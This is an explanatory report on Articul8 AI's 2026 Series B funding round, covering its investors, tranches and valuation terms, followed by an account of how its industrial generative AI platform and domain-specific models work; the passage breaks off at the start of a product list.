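# Articul8 AI's 2026 Series B funding round

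## What is Articul8, and what do the terms of a funding round mean?

Articul8 AI is a company in Santa Clara, California, that sells generative AI software to large businesses, chiefly in energy, manufacturing, finance and semiconductors. It began as a project inside the chipmaker Intel and became a separate company in January 2024. In early January 2026, Articul8 (2026) announced that it had closed the first part of a Series B, usually a startup's second large round of venture funding. The lead investor was the venture capital firm Adara Ventures. Articul8 expected the whole round to raise about $70 million and lift its valuation above $500 million. The first part raised more than $35 million, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in SiliconANGLE's *Articul8 reels in $35M+ for its AI application platform* (2026). On 16 June 2026, Articul8 (2026) announced that it had completed the round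 at a pre-money valuation of $500 million. It did not name the last investor, an industrial software company, or give the total raised.

### From an Intel project to a separate company

The software grew out of Intel's work with the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Nellis (2024) reported for Reuters, in *Intel spins out AI software firm with backing from DigitalBridge*, that Intel used one of its own supercomputers to build a system that could read text and images, using a mix of open-source and in-house technology. Because BCG was concerned about privacy and security, Intel adapted the system to run inside BCG's own data centres. According to Futurum Group's analyst commentary on the launch, *Intel and DigitalBridge Group Announce the Formation of Articul8*, BCG staff could question the firm's knowledge base in ordinary language instead of having to search it by keyword.

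Articul8 began as a way for Intel to sell chips, according to Arun Subramaniyan, who led the work there and now runs the company (Chowdhry, 2025, *Articul8*). He said that in late 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, his team delivered a specialised model to a customer to show off Intel's accelerators, the processors it makes for AI work. The customer then asked to license the software, and Subramaniyan wrote a business case for a separate company and took it to investors. He did not name the customer, though BCG fits the description, since its global chair, Rich Lesser, said in January 2024 that the collaboration had begun nearly two years earlier. Subramaniyan told Nellis at the time of the launch that many other potential customers were also reluctant to hand their data to large cloud companies and feared runaway costs once thousands of employees began to use such systems.

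Intel and DigitalBridge, an asset manager that invests in data centres, cell towers and fibre networks, announced the new company, Articul8, on 3 January 2024. Intel (2024) stated that it started with intellectual property and technology developed at Intel. DigitalBridge's venture arm, DigitalBridge Ventures, was the lead investor. Intel, Fin Capital, Mindset Ventures, Communitas Capital, GiantLeap Capital, GS Futures and Zain Group also took stakes. Subramaniyan has since called this financing the company's Series A.

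The separation was only partial. Intel and Articul8 agreed to keep cooperating on sales, and the platform ran first on Intel's Xeon processors and Gaudi accelerators, although Intel said it would support other hardware too. Keith Kirkpatrick, the analyst who wrote Futurum Group's commentary, inferred that Intel mainly wanted to increase demand for its chips, since generative AI needs a great deal of computing power and a software company with large corporate customers could bring Intel hardware buyers. His inference is reasonable, though Futurum discloses that it does or has done business with companies it covers. Intel also had a more general motive, because it was seeking outside capital for several of its units at the time. Nellis mentioned the deal alongside the earlier spinout of the car-chip firm Mobileye and a planned share listing for Intel's programmable-chip business.

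Intel has since become a customer as well. SiliconANGLE reported that Intel's engineers use an assistant built on Articul8's software to troubleshoot equipment in chip factories. Because Intel is also a shareholder and the source of Articul8's original technology, its business is weaker evidence of outside demand than an unrelated company's would be.

### What the parties kept private

Intel's executives told Nellis that Articul8 would have an independent board and that Intel would remain a shareholder, but declined to give the value of the deal or say whether Intel was keeping a majority. A week later Pillsbury (2024), the law firm that advised Articul8, described the transaction as a financing and an "asset spinoff" whose terms were not public. In an asset spinoff, a parent company moves particular assets, in this case software and intellectual property, into a new business. Intel did not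 say in its announcement whether it had transferred the intellectual property outright or licensed it, or what it had received in return besides its shares.

In January 2026, Articul8 announced a valuation of over $500 million, which it described as a five-fold increase on its Series A. The company's figures imply a valuation of roughly $100 million at its 2024 launch, but they don't show how much cash the first investors put in or how those investors and Intel divided the shares. The division matters because a majority shareholder can usually choose the board and decide whether to sell the company. Even if Intel started with a majority, it may have lost it through dilution, which happens when a company issues new shares and existing owners who don't buy any end up with a smaller percentage of the company.

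### The founder

Subramaniyan trained as an aerospace engineer at the Madras Institute of Technology and earned a doctorate at Purdue University. According to NDTV's *How Articul8 CEO Arun Subramaniyan Moved From Aerospace To Artificial Intelligence*, he joined GE Global Research in 2009 and rose to manage research and development there. In 2017 he moved to GE's oil and gas digital business and then to Baker Hughes, an oilfield services company, where he was vice president for data science. In 2019 he became head of machine learning, quantum computing and high-performance computing at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. He joined Intel in 2022 as a vice president for cloud and AI.

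Subramaniyan's posts and dates are straightforward, but his achievements are harder to assess. He told Chowdhry that at AWS he enabled the COVID-19 simulations that led to California's first lockdown, and that he helped build a business to $1 billion in annual recurring revenue. Adara Ventures, the lead investor, credits him in *Announcing our investment in Articul8* (2026) with initiatives that grew to over $1 billion in revenue. Neither he nor Adara named the business or said how large his part in it was, and both stand to gain from a favorable account.

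Subramaniyan's years in heavy industry help to explain the company's change in focus. In 2024 Intel listed the customers' industries as financial services, aerospace, semiconductors and telecommunications. By January 2026 Adara's partner Alberto Echeverri was putting energy and manufacturing first, which are much closer to Subramaniyan's work at GE and Baker Hughes.

### Rounds, tranches and valuations

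Staff at the SEC (2024), the US securities regulator, define a funding round as a set period in which a company raises money from investors on the same or similar terms. The first is usually a seed round, followed by lettered rounds. A Series A commonly funds a company that has some early customers and proof that its idea works. With a Series B, a company typically expands production and looks for more customers. By Series C, it may be preparing to list on a stock exchange. These labels are industry conventions with no legal force, so a round's letter is a poor guide to a company's size.

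A funding round can close in parts, called tranches. Companies do this when some investors are ready to sign and others are not. When a company announces a first tranche, investors have committed the money in that tranche, but the total for the round is still a plan.

The valuation determines how much of the company the new money buys. A pre-money valuation is the value that the company and its investors agree on before the new money goes in. The post-money valuation adds the new money, and an investor's share is the investment divided by the post-money valuation. SEC staff illustrate the difference with an investor who puts $250,000 into a company "at a $1 million valuation". If the $1 million is pre-money, the company is worth $1.25 million after the investment and the investor owns 20 per cent. If it is post-money, the $1 million includes the investor's cash, so the founders' part is worth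 $750,000 and the investor owns 25 per cent. A press release that gives a valuation without specifying the type could mean either, so it matters that Articul8 specified "pre-money" in June 2026 but had not done so in January.

A venture capital fund such as Adara invests so that it can later sell its shares at a profit. A strategic investor invests partly for business reasons, such as plans to use or resell the product. Articul8 uses the term loosely, applying it to DigitalBridge as well as Intel, but the unnamed software company that completed the Series B is a clear case because it signed a commercial partnership at the same time. The price a strategic investor pays is harder to interpret than a fund's. The investor may accept a high valuation because it expects to gain from the partnership, or it may get favourable commercial terms that the share price doesn't reflect.

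### Contracts, recurring revenue and recognised revenue

Young software companies describe their sales with several measures, which can differ widely for the same business. Total contract value (TCV) is the value of signed contracts over their entire term, including what the company has not yet earned or received. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the yearly value of subscriptions and other repeating contracts at a given moment. Recognised revenue is the amount accounting rules let the company count because it has delivered the service.

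Suppose a hypothetical software company has one customer, which signs a three-year contract for $9 million. On the day of signing, TCV is $9 million, ARR is $3 million and recognised revenue is zero. After six months of even delivery, recognised revenue is $1.5 million, while TCV and ARR are unchanged. If the customer paid for the first year in advance, the company has $3 million in the bank, but half of that is for work it has not yet done. By the end of the third year, it has recognised the full $9 million. If the customer does not renew, ARR then falls to zero, but the total value of all contracts ever signed stays at $9 million.

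A cumulative TCV, the kind of figure Articul8 cited in June 2026, can keep rising while current business shrinks. ARR is a better guide to the present, but accounting rules do not define it, so companies have some freedom to decide what counts as recurring. They might include a contract that the customer can cancel at short notice, or a pilot project that may become a subscription. Only recognised revenue follows a common standard, and an auditor can check it against invoices and deliveries. Articul8 has no publicly traded shares, so it does not file the audited accounts that a listed company must publish, and outsiders see the sales figures it chooses to release.

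### Why a valuation is not a market price

A company on a stock exchange is usually valued by its market capitalisation, which is the number of shares multiplied by the share price. Many people buy and sell each day, and those who think the price is too high can sell or bet against it. A private company's valuation comes from a negotiation between the company and a handful of investors. Someone who thought $500 million was too much for Articul8 could decline to invest, but that would not affect the price. Trading between investors does not quickly correct the valuation afterwards either. Private shares have few buyers, and US rules restrict their resale, as the SEC glossary explains.

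The number is still informative, because investors in a round normally examine a company's accounts and contracts before they pay, and they put their own money at risk. But new investors in venture rounds usually buy preferred shares, which carry rights that common shares, the kind founders and employees typically hold, do not. The most important is often the liquidation preference, a right to be paid before other shareholders if someone buys the company or it closes down. Preferred shares may also carry protection against dilution, a claim to dividends, or a say over major transactions.

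A second invented example shows the effect on price. An investor puts $10 million into a company at a pre-money valuation of $90 million, so the post-money valuation, the headline figure, is $100 million. The investor receives a tenth of the shares, with the right either to take the $10 million back first in a sale or to share in the proceeds in proportion to its stake. If a buyer later pays $200 million, the investor takes a tenth, or $20 million. If a buyer pays only $40 million, the investor takes back the $10 million and the other shareholders divide $30 million, a third of the $90 million that the headline valuation implied for them. Because the investor's shares lose less in a bad outcome, each was worth more than an ordinary share when the investor bought it. Yet the headline valuation applies the price of the investor's shares to every share in the company.

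The size of the overstatement depends on the rights that investors obtain and on the chance of a poor sale. *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) estimates it for 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, using the financial terms in legal filings to value each class of share separately. On average, the reported post-money valuation was 48 per cent above the paper's estimate of fair value, and for 14 companies it was more than double.

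Some of the rights go well beyond getting one's money back first. In the preprint of their paper, Gornall and Strebulaev (2019) found that 15 per cent of the unicorns had guaranteed recent investors a certain return if the company went public, 24 per cent had given them a veto over going public at a lower price, and 30 per cent had ranked them ahead of all other investors. Common shares had none of these protections, and the pair estimated that they were overvalued by 56 per cent. After adjusting for the terms, they valued 65 of the 135 companies at less than $1 billion.

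These figures come from a valuation model, not actual sales, and the companies in the sample had reported valuations at least twice as high as Articul8's, so subtracting 48 per cent from $500 million would not give a reliable value for Articul8. The company has not published the rights attached to its Series B shares. If they carry only a simple preference and the company does well, $500 million could be only slightly more than a buyer would pay for the whole company. Stronger guarantees would make the gap larger.

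## Who invested in the Series B, when and at what price?

Articul8 sold its Series B shares in two parts, announced a little over five months apart. It said the buyers in the first part were Adara Ventures, NXC Corporation, Aditya Birla Ventures and unnamed "other strategic investors." For the second part, it described a single unnamed buyer, the industrial software company. The amount each investor paid is not public.

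### The timetable and the total

News of the first tranche came out on 7 January 2026. SiliconANGLE, citing TechCrunch, put it at more than $35 million, about half of the $70 million Articul8 planned to raise. The company expected a "final, strategic Series B closing" in the first quarter, once it had decided which long-term partners would take part. The announcement of completion came on 16 June, eleven weeks after the quarter ended. Companies sometimes receive the money well before they announce it, so the actual delay may have been shorter.

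It is unclear whether the round reached $70 million. In June, Articul8 gave neither a total nor the size of the last investment, and it did not repeat the January target. *Adara Ventures Leads Articul8 $70 Million Series B*, a notice from Gunderson Dettmer, the law firm that represented Adara, does give that figure. But the firm had published the notice by February, when the round was still open, so the figure must be the planned amount.

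Articul8 may have withheld the round's total to protect the last investor, which evidently wanted privacy. The size of the first tranche was already in the press, so anyone could have subtracted it from a published total to estimate what that investor paid. Or the round may have fallen short, and Articul8 preferred not to draw attention to it. The company's silence is consistent with both explanations. The total is known only to exceed $35 million, since the software company's money came on top of the first tranche.

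### Adara Ventures

Adara, the lead investor, was founded in 2005 and manages over $400 million. It concentrates on early-stage companies in fields including cybersecurity, data infrastructure, space and energy technology. A lead investor usually negotiates the price and main terms, and the others join on the same basis, so Adara probably had more influence on the valuation than any other investor. It is unlikely to have supplied the whole $35 million first tranche, because that would be close to 9 per cent of everything it manages, and venture firms generally spread their money more widely.

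In a statement on 8 January, Adara Ventures partner Alberto Echeverri explained why the firm had invested. He argued that most generative AI products are "generic chatbots or model wrappers" that cope badly with scattered data, complicated workflows and strict security rules, so many businesses run trials that never lead to everyday use. He expected Articul8 to do better because customers can run its software inside their own systems and because it trains models for particular industries. He also praised the management team and promised to support the company's growth, but didn't mention any specific help beyond money.

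Adara knew Articul8's chief executive, Arun Subramaniyan, before the deal became public. The statement includes a photograph of him at the firm's 2025 investor conference. Adara's decision to pay this price is some evidence that the business is sound. Its public praise is much weaker evidence, because it already owned shares by then.

### Aditya Birla Ventures

Aditya Birla Ventures is the venture arm of the Aditya Birla Group, an Indian conglomerate whose businesses include aluminium and cement. It invested in the first tranche but did not disclose the amount, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Aditya Birla Ventures Bets on US Generative AI Firm Articul8*.

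Its founder, Aryaman Vikram Birla, was more specific than Echeverri about what he could offer. In a statement in StartupTalky's *Articul8 AI Raises Series B with Aditya Birla Ventures*, he said he wanted to open the group's "global ecosystem and network" to the companies he backs. This could be worth more to Articul8 than the cash. A conglomerate that runs smelters and cement works has the kind of equipment, maintenance records and engineering documents that Articul8's software is meant to handle, and an introduction from a shareholder may shorten a long sales process. Birla did not say that any group company had placed an order.

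### Which NXC?

The investor NXC Corporation is most likely the South Korean holding company of the online games business Nexon, but SiliconANGLE called it a chipmaker and Entrepreneur described it as "Japan-based".

The name and line of work both match exactly. According to Game Industry Library (2026), NXC Corporation holds 46.9 per cent of Nexon, 31.3 per cent directly and 15.6 per cent through other entities. NXC and its other subsidiaries work mainly in investment and outside gaming. NXC has also invested in a private American technology company before. Pulse's *Nexon's holding co. NXC invests $16 mn in Elon Musk's SpaceX* (2021) describes NXC's purchase of convertible preferred shares in a $1.9 billion SpaceX round in August 2020.

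The conflicting descriptions have plausible explanations, but these are guesses. Nexon is based and listed in Tokyo, which could have led a reporter to place its parent in Japan. "Chipmaker" may come from confusing the parent with NXP, a Dutch semiconductor company whose name differs by one letter.

A third similar name is NXVP, a Korean venture capital firm that NXC founded in 2017 and closed the following year. Bizhankook's *NXVP, Revived by Kim Jung-ju's Two Daughters, Begins Full-Scale Investment Activities* reports that it returned in 2025 under Wise Kids, a company owned by the two daughters of Nexon's late founder. NXC told Bizhankook that NXVP was a separate legal entity and not an affiliate. Since Articul8 named NXC Corporation, NXVP is probably not the investor.

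NXC does not seem to have publicly confirmed the investment or explained what it brings to Articul8, so there is some doubt about whether it took part. Articul8 grouped NXC with its "strategic investors", but a games holding company has no obvious use for software that reads engineering drawings. NXC probably invested for the financial return.

### The existing shareholders

It is less clear which of Articul8's earlier backers put in new money. Lightscape Partners, a firm that invests in young AI companies, welcomed the round in *Our Investment in Articul8* and called the valuation a "meaningful step up" from its initial investment in early 2024. Lightscape already held shares, so it had good reason to be pleased, but it did not say that it had bought more. Intel did not mention Lightscape among the investors when it launched Articul8 in January 2024, but it did not present its list as complete.

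Lightscape's founders are Jim Rowen, a former chief operating officer of the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, and Sohail Khalid, who has started and sold several companies. They offer the businesses they back strategic advice, introductions and help finding customers. Their stated reason for backing Articul8 differs slightly from Adara's. They said the main difficulty in corporate AI is less the quality of the model than everything around it, such as old computer systems, data access rules, and continual monitoring and retraining after installation.

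It is also unclear whether Intel and DigitalBridge bought Series B shares. In January Articul8 referred to their "ongoing support", and Adara Ventures wrote of their "continued support". Either phrase could mean that they invested in the round, or only that they kept their existing shares and stayed on good terms with the company. The difference affects how much of Articul8 they own. If the company was worth $500 million before the round and raised $70 million, an existing shareholder who bought nothing would see its percentage stake fall by about an eighth, for example from 20 per cent to 17.5 per cent.

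DigitalBridge may also have a new owner. On 29 December 2025, about a week before the first tranche became public, SoftBank Group (2025) announced an agreement to buy it for an enterprise value of about $4.0 billion, including debt. DigitalBridge's lawyers, Simpson Thacher, put the price at $16.00 a share in cash and expected the purchase to close in the second half of 2026, subject to regulators' approval (*DigitalBridge to be Acquired by SoftBank in $4 Billion Transaction*, 2026). On that schedule, DigitalBridge was still independent when Articul8 announced the end of its round in June. It is unclear whether the purchase has since closed.

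Articul8 and Adara both mentioned SoftBank's pending $4 billion purchase of DigitalBridge in their January announcements, but SoftBank did not choose to back Articul8. It wanted DigitalBridge for its digital infrastructure, and a stake in one small software company can hardly have mattered to a purchase of that size. If the deal goes through, SoftBank will acquire an indirect link to Articul8. How much of the stake it would own depends on whether DigitalBridge holds the shares for itself or for outside investors in a fund, which neither company has explained.

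### The unnamed software company

Articul8 described its last investor as a "global industrial software leader" with thousands of customers in industries that depend on heavy equipment. The investor's products cover asset lifecycle management (tracking equipment from purchase to scrapping), engineering simulation and the running of industrial sites. Several large vendors sell such software, so the description doesn't identify the investor. Nobody appears to have named it publicly since June.

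The investment came with a commercial agreement under which Articul8's platform will become the main generative AI component of the partner's next products. Articul8 expects the agreement to add substantially to its recurring revenue. Subramaniyan said the partner had extensively compared the available systems and had chosen Articul8 for its accuracy, repeatability, security and total cost. Neither company has published the results of that comparison or named the rivals in it.

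A software company that plans to build on a small supplier's technology has good reasons to buy shares in it. The money makes the supplier less likely to fail, and a shareholder can often get better information about the business than an ordinary customer. The software company's orders should also raise the supplier's value, and as a shareholder it keeps part of that gain. But the investment could hurt Articul8, because other industrial software vendors may hesitate to rely on a company partly owned by a competitor, particularly if they don't know which competitor it is.

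The investment is hard to assess because the partner is anonymous and every detail about it comes from Articul8. If the partner's name were public, outsiders could look for its own account of the deal, ask whether it also uses other AI suppliers, and judge how much the sum mattered to it.

### What the investors paid

Articul8 put the pre-money valuation at $500 million. If the round raised the planned $70 million, the post-money valuation was $570 million, and the new shares made up about 12.3 per cent of the company (70/570).

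The total may not have been $70 million, and the meaning of the $500 million figure is not entirely clear. In June Articul8 gave a pre-money valuation of $500 million for the completed round. This most naturally means the value before any Series B money arrived, but it could also mean the value just before the last tranche, when the company already had the first $35 million. In January Articul8 had written that the round would bring its valuation to "over $500M" on completion. That sounds like a post-money figure, which could be $570 million or barely above $500 million.

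The table shows the calculation for each case. The $50 million in the second row is an invented figure for a round that fell short. The third row assumes two tranches of $35 million at the same share price.

| Assumption | Value before the round | Money raised | Value after the round | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million before the whole round, target met | $500 million | $70 million | $570 million | 12.3% |
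| $500 million before the whole round, target missed | $500 million | $50 million | $550 million | 9.1% |
| $500 million before the last tranche only | $465 million | $70 million | $535 million | 13.1% |
| $500 million after the whole round | $430 million | $70 million | $500 million | 14.0% |

The first row fits the wording of both announcements best. The last is right only if Articul8 misused the term "pre-money" in June or changed the price between the two tranches. In all four cases, the Series B investors together bought between a tenth and a seventh of the company, give or take a percentage point. If the software company supplied the whole second half of a $70 million round, it owns about 6 per cent.

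These percentages assume that all the money paid for newly issued shares. In some rounds, part of it goes to founders, employees or early investors selling their shares, so the company receives less cash and the remaining shareholders are diluted less. Articul8 has not mentioned any such sales.

At least one trade publication gave the valuation as the amount raised. Enterprise AI World titled its article *Articul8 AI Secures $500M in Recent Funding Round*, although the text correctly calls the $500 million a pre-money valuation. Articul8 planned to raise about a seventh of that. The mistake is easy to make when a company announces its valuation but not the total raised.

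### Was it a five-fold rise?

Articul8 said the new valuation was five times that of its Series A. This implies a Series A valuation of about $100 million, but no independent figure has come out to check the claim against.

The multiple also depends on which valuations the company compared. An early investor mostly cares about the share price, and its rise can be estimated by dividing the new pre-money valuation by the old post-money valuation, since both cover the shares that existed between the two rounds. If Articul8 was worth $100 million after its Series A money arrived, the new pre-money valuation of $500 million means the share price did rise five-fold. If $100 million was instead the value before the Series A, and investors then added, for illustration, $20 million, the old post-money valuation would be $120 million and the rise a little over four-fold. Any shares issued to employees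 between the two rounds would reduce the rise further.

Comparing post-money valuations gives a 5.7-fold increase, from $100 million to $570 million, but this overstates the company's gain because part of the increase is the new investors' cash. Articul8 did not explain which method it used. Five-fold is plausible as a round number, and on most reasonable assumptions the early shareholders' stakes rose on paper to several times their earlier value.

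Articul8 also said that it had achieved the increase in less than two years. The company launched on 3 January 2024, two years and a few days before news of the first tranche. The claim is accurate if the Series B investors agreed the price before the end of 2025, or if the Series A closed somewhat after the launch. The full Series B closed nearly two and a half years after the launch.

### What "oversubscribed" can mean

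In January, Articul8 called the whole Series B oversubscribed, meaning that investors had offered more money than the company wanted to take. Adara Ventures said this only of the first tranche. The two claims are quite different because Articul8 had by then closed on only about half the money it planned to raise, and it didn't announce the rest until June.

Adara's version is consistent with what happened. Articul8 may have set aside about $35 million for financial investors, received offers for more than that, and kept the remainder for partners who could also bring business. If so, it could have filled the round in January but preferred to wait. Such partners are slow to invest because a large software company has to test the technology, negotiate a commercial contract and get its management to approve the investment, and a delay in any of these holds up the others. Articul8 had said in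 January that the last tranche would be strategic and that it was choosing among partners. In June it announced a strategic partner that had carried out a long evaluation.

Nobody outside the deal can check the claim of oversubscription. A company can set the size of a tranche after seeing the demand, and then describe almost any tranche as oversubscribed. The offers may also have been non-binding expressions of interest. If investors were competing for more shares than Articul8 wanted to sell at this price, it is unclear why half the round was still open five months later. In January the company was also expecting "additional long-term partners", but in June it announced only one. Others may have dropped out or invested without publicity.

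The price somewhat supports the more favorable interpretation of the delay. A company that struggles to finish a round often has to accept a lower valuation, but Articul8 announced completion at $500 million pre-money, at least as high as the figure it gave in January. This is not conclusive, because the last investor may have obtained better terms instead of a lower price. On balance, an eleven-week delay is unremarkable for a deal that combined an investment with a product agreement. Neither the delay nor the word "oversubscribed" is good evidence of how the round went.

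### What the money is for

In January Articul8 planned to spend the proceeds on global expansion, its "proprietary reasoning technology" and support for customers in North America, Europe, Asia and Latin America. Adara Ventures' list of planned uses included industry-specific models and software that lets different AI agents work together.

By June the emphasis had shifted slightly. Articul8 put "go-to-market expansion" first, which generally means hiring sales staff, marketing and signing up resellers, and continued development of industry models second. It also replaced Asia with Japan in its list of regions. According to Lightscape Partners, the Japanese IT services company Itochu Techno-Solutions already used Articul8's products.

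Articul8 has not published a budget, so it is not known how the money is split between sales and research, or how long it should last. The company's later products don't clearly show how it was spent. On 28 October 2026 Articul8 launched Bivia, a model that makes small decisions for AI agents, such as whether a maintenance record matches a photograph of the equipment, so that they need not call a more expensive generative model each time. In the announcement, *Articul8 launches Bivia* (IT Business Net, 2026), Subramaniyan said that the company had been using decision models internally for more than three years. If so, the work began before Articul8 separated from Intel, and the Series B can have paid for only the last part of it.

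## What does Articul8 sell, and how does it work?

Articul8's main product is a software platform that answers technical questions using a company's own records. Customers can subscribe to the whole platform or pay per call for individual agents, which are programs that use AI models to do one kind of task. The company also makes domain-specific models, which are AI models with extra training in one field, such as electric power. Subramaniyan and Articul8's head of product management, Parvathi Letha, explained the platform at a Tech Field Day vendor presentation.

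### Finding out why a pump failed

Suppose a cooling-water pump at a power station shuts down and an engineer wants to know why. The pump is invented, but the steps below follow Letha and Subramaniyan's description. The evidence is scattered across the manufacturer's PDF manual, a database of vibration readings, a technician's typed note about the last repair, and an engineering drawing of the pipe layout.

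Articul8's Data Perception software prepares this material before anyone asks a question. It takes in the text, tables, images, drawings and sensor records and builds a knowledge graph, a store of items and the links between them. The graph links the pump to its motor, its bearings, the sensor that measures their temperature, and each past repair.

The software also stores vectors, according to *Executive Summary* (Townsend, 2026), an assessment of the platform for the advisory firm The CTO Advisor. A vector is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage or picture. Passages with similar meanings have similar numbers, so a search for "bearing overheating" can find a note that reads "drive end running hot". The graph shows which of two identical, adjacent pumps the hot bearing belongs to, which a vector search cannot do.

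Articul8's reasoning software, ModelMesh, then splits the engineer's question into parts: what the sensors recorded in the hours before the shutdown, whether any reading passed the manufacturer's limit, and what technicians had changed recently. For each part, it picks a model or agent from a library of hundreds. One agent specialises in time series, which are measurements taken at successive moments, and could examine the vibration data. Another reads tables and could find the limit in the manual. A model specialised in energy could then assess whether the pattern fits a worn bearing or a blocked inlet.

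Some of the models in the library are not language models, according to DBTA's *Articul8 Debuts New GenAI Solution Enabling Enterprises to Rapidly Explore Insights*. This makes sense because an ordinary statistical program can detect a rise in vibration more cheaply and reliably than a language model.

The engineer might learn that the bearing ran dry after a technician used the wrong grease. The software also provides a record of its steps, so the engineer can open the repair note and check the answer. If the software has confused the two pumps, the engineer can correct it, and the graph keeps the correction for later questions. Letha and Subramaniyan said the platform had cut similar investigations in the semiconductor industry from days to hours.

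The record matters because errors accumulate. If an answer depends on five steps, and each has a 95 per cent chance of being right independently of the others, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. A log lets the engineer find the bad step without repeating the whole investigation, though it doesn't improve those odds. The engineer can see from the log that the energy model identified the bearing as the cause and which documents it was given, but not how the neural network produced that answer.

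Articul8 also claims that customers need not clean up their files first, according to National Law Review's *Articul8 Showcases Multi-Agent Reasoning System to Advance Aerospace Engineering*. That would save a lot of time at a plant with decades of records, but the software can still draw false conclusions from messy files. If two old databases use the same tag number for different pumps, the graph may join their histories, and every later answer about either pump could be wrong. The agents also can't find information that was never recorded, such as which grease a technician used.

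Letha and Subramaniyan said that the platform adapts its output to each user's style of making decisions, which seems an awkward fit for this kind of work. Two engineers who ask why the pump failed should get the same diagnosis, even if the platform presents it differently to each of them. It is unclear whether the platform adapts only the presentation.

### ModelMesh and AgentMesh

Articul8 has also used the name AgentMesh for software that coordinates agents, but AgentMesh does not appear to have replaced ModelMesh. The clearest evidence is a joint announcement by Articul8 and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers on 14 July 2026, four weeks after the Series B closed, which still listed ModelMesh as the company's reasoning engine (ASME, 2026).

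It is harder to establish how ModelMesh and AgentMesh divide the work. In May 2026 Townsend described ModelMesh as an "agent-of-agents" that already directs models, data, tools and other agents, which leaves little for a separate product to do. AgentMesh may be a newer layer on top of ModelMesh or a name for the part of it that handles agents. Articul8 does not seem to have explained the difference.

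Other companies also sell software that divides work among agents. Townsend compared Articul8 with Kamiwaza, whose platform also runs on the customer's own hardware. Townsend thinks Articul8 is better at choosing a model for each task, while Kamiwaza is better at deciding whether an agent has permission to use particular data. A power company with many outside contractors might care more about permissions. Townsend worked from product pages, press coverage and similar documents, and did not list any test of the software. The CTO Advisor discloses a commercial relationship with Articul8.

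### How Articul8 trains its models

AWS's customer story *Articul8 AI bridges the industrial expertise gap with specialized Llama 4 models* (2026) gives the fullest recent account of the training, and centres on an 88 per cent score on Articul8's own energy benchmark. Articul8 starts with Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta trained on a huge collection of general text and images and released with open weights in April 2025. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download the weights, which are the numbers that determine the model's behaviour.

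Articul8 then continues the pretraining on technical and scientific documents, using the same method as Meta's original training. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training software then adjusts the weights to make the real next token more likely. The penalty for each prediction is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so the weights change most when the model gave the correct token a low probability. After training on enough maintenance manuals, the model gives a high probability to "cavitation" in a passage about low pressure at a pump's inlet.

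This stage teaches the model a field's vocabulary and facts but not how to answer an engineer's question. Articul8 teaches that by alternating between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on sample questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

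Reinforcement learning is easier when software can check a model's answers. Articul8's semiconductor model writes Verilog, a language for describing chip designs, and software can automatically check whether the code compiles and passes its tests. No program can check a diagnosis of a pump failure in the same way, so experts have to judge it, which is one reason partners matter. Articul8 developed its energy model with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research body for the electricity industry. Townsend says the company can also train on synthetic data, which consists of artificial examples derived from a customer's records.

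Training a model this large takes many chips, spread across many machines. Meta says Maverick has about 400 billion parameters, or weights. At two bytes each, they take up 800 gigabytes, far more than one chip can hold, and the training software needs further memory for its own working numbers. If one machine fails, the others may have to stop. If each machine breaks down once every 1,000 days on average, a job on 200 machines will have a breakdown about every five days.

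Articul8 uses an Amazon service, SageMaker HyperPod, to manage this. HyperPod detects a failed machine, replaces it and resumes the job from a saved copy. ZenML's *Scaling domain specific model training with distributed infrastructure* describes the monitoring tools that go with it, which track the health of the machines and how fast they read and write data.

Amazon's figures for the benefit are large but vague. According to HKU SPACE's *Accelerating Articul8’s domain-specific model development with Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* (2025), a repost of an Amazon technical article, the service cut deployment time by a factor of four and total cost of ownership by a factor of five. Shroff, an author of the article, linked the fourfold saving to the semiconductor model. AWS separately credits HyperPod with a 35 per cent rise in Articul8's productivity. All these figures depend on what Articul8 was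 doing before. A company that restarted failed jobs by hand would gain far more than one that already had good software to restart them. Amazon also sells the service, so it had reason to choose flattering comparisons.

In its April 2026 account, AWS did not say how much text Articul8 trained on, how many chips it used or how long the training took. Those numbers would help outsiders estimate what a rival would have to spend to make a similar model and how quickly Articul8 could repeat the work on a newer base model.

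Townsend found that all of Articul8's documented training ran on NVIDIA processors in Amazon's cloud, so that training has not created the demand for Intel's chips that Futurum's analyst thought Intel wanted.

### What rests on Meta's models

Meta supplied the architecture, the original weights and most of the general ability. Articul8 chose the technical documents, did the later training that produced the new weights, and built the software around the models, including ModelMesh, Data Perception and the agents.

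Felipe Viana, Articul8's head of applied research, told AWS that Llama was the first solid base for a single system handling both text and images. Before that, the company had to coordinate separate models for each. Viana argued that a simpler system is also more stable, and that customers notice the stability even though benchmarks don't measure it.

AWS warned that if every utility uses the same general-purpose model, they will differ only in how well they word their requests. Articul8 faces a similar problem because any competitor can download Maverick, so its advantage has to come from its documents, experts and software. A licence for material that others cannot obtain would be worth more than the training method, which is now fairly standard.

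Articul8 almost certainly built the first versions of its supply-chain models on a base older than Llama 4, because it launched them on 4 April 2025 (Articul8, 2025), the day before Meta released Llama 4. Townsend lists the supply-chain models, along with the energy, semiconductor and finance models, as versions of Llama 4 Maverick. If that list is right, Articul8 must have rebuilt the supply-chain models later, which would be a good sign because it would mean the company can move its specialised training from one base model to another.

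AWS also praised the models for "keeping parameter counts low", which is only partly true of anything built on Maverick. Maverick consists of many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters are active at a time. This makes it fast for its size, but the computer still has to hold all 400 billion in memory.

Subramaniyan has since said that a domain-specific model doesn't have to be small. In Business Standard's *Large models aren't the answer to every enterprise AI problem* (2026), an interview from October, he said that a model's size depends on the amount of data and the difficulty of the customer's task. Some models Articul8 is building for pharmaceutical companies have close to half a trillion parameters, because those customers hold about 50 years of data that nobody else has. This makes sense as engineering,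 but it weakens the argument that specialised models are cheap to run. A model of that size may still be worth buying if it is more accurate, or if the customer cannot send its data elsewhere.

### The product range

Articul8 sells directly and through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Databricks. The table lists its main products other than the platform.
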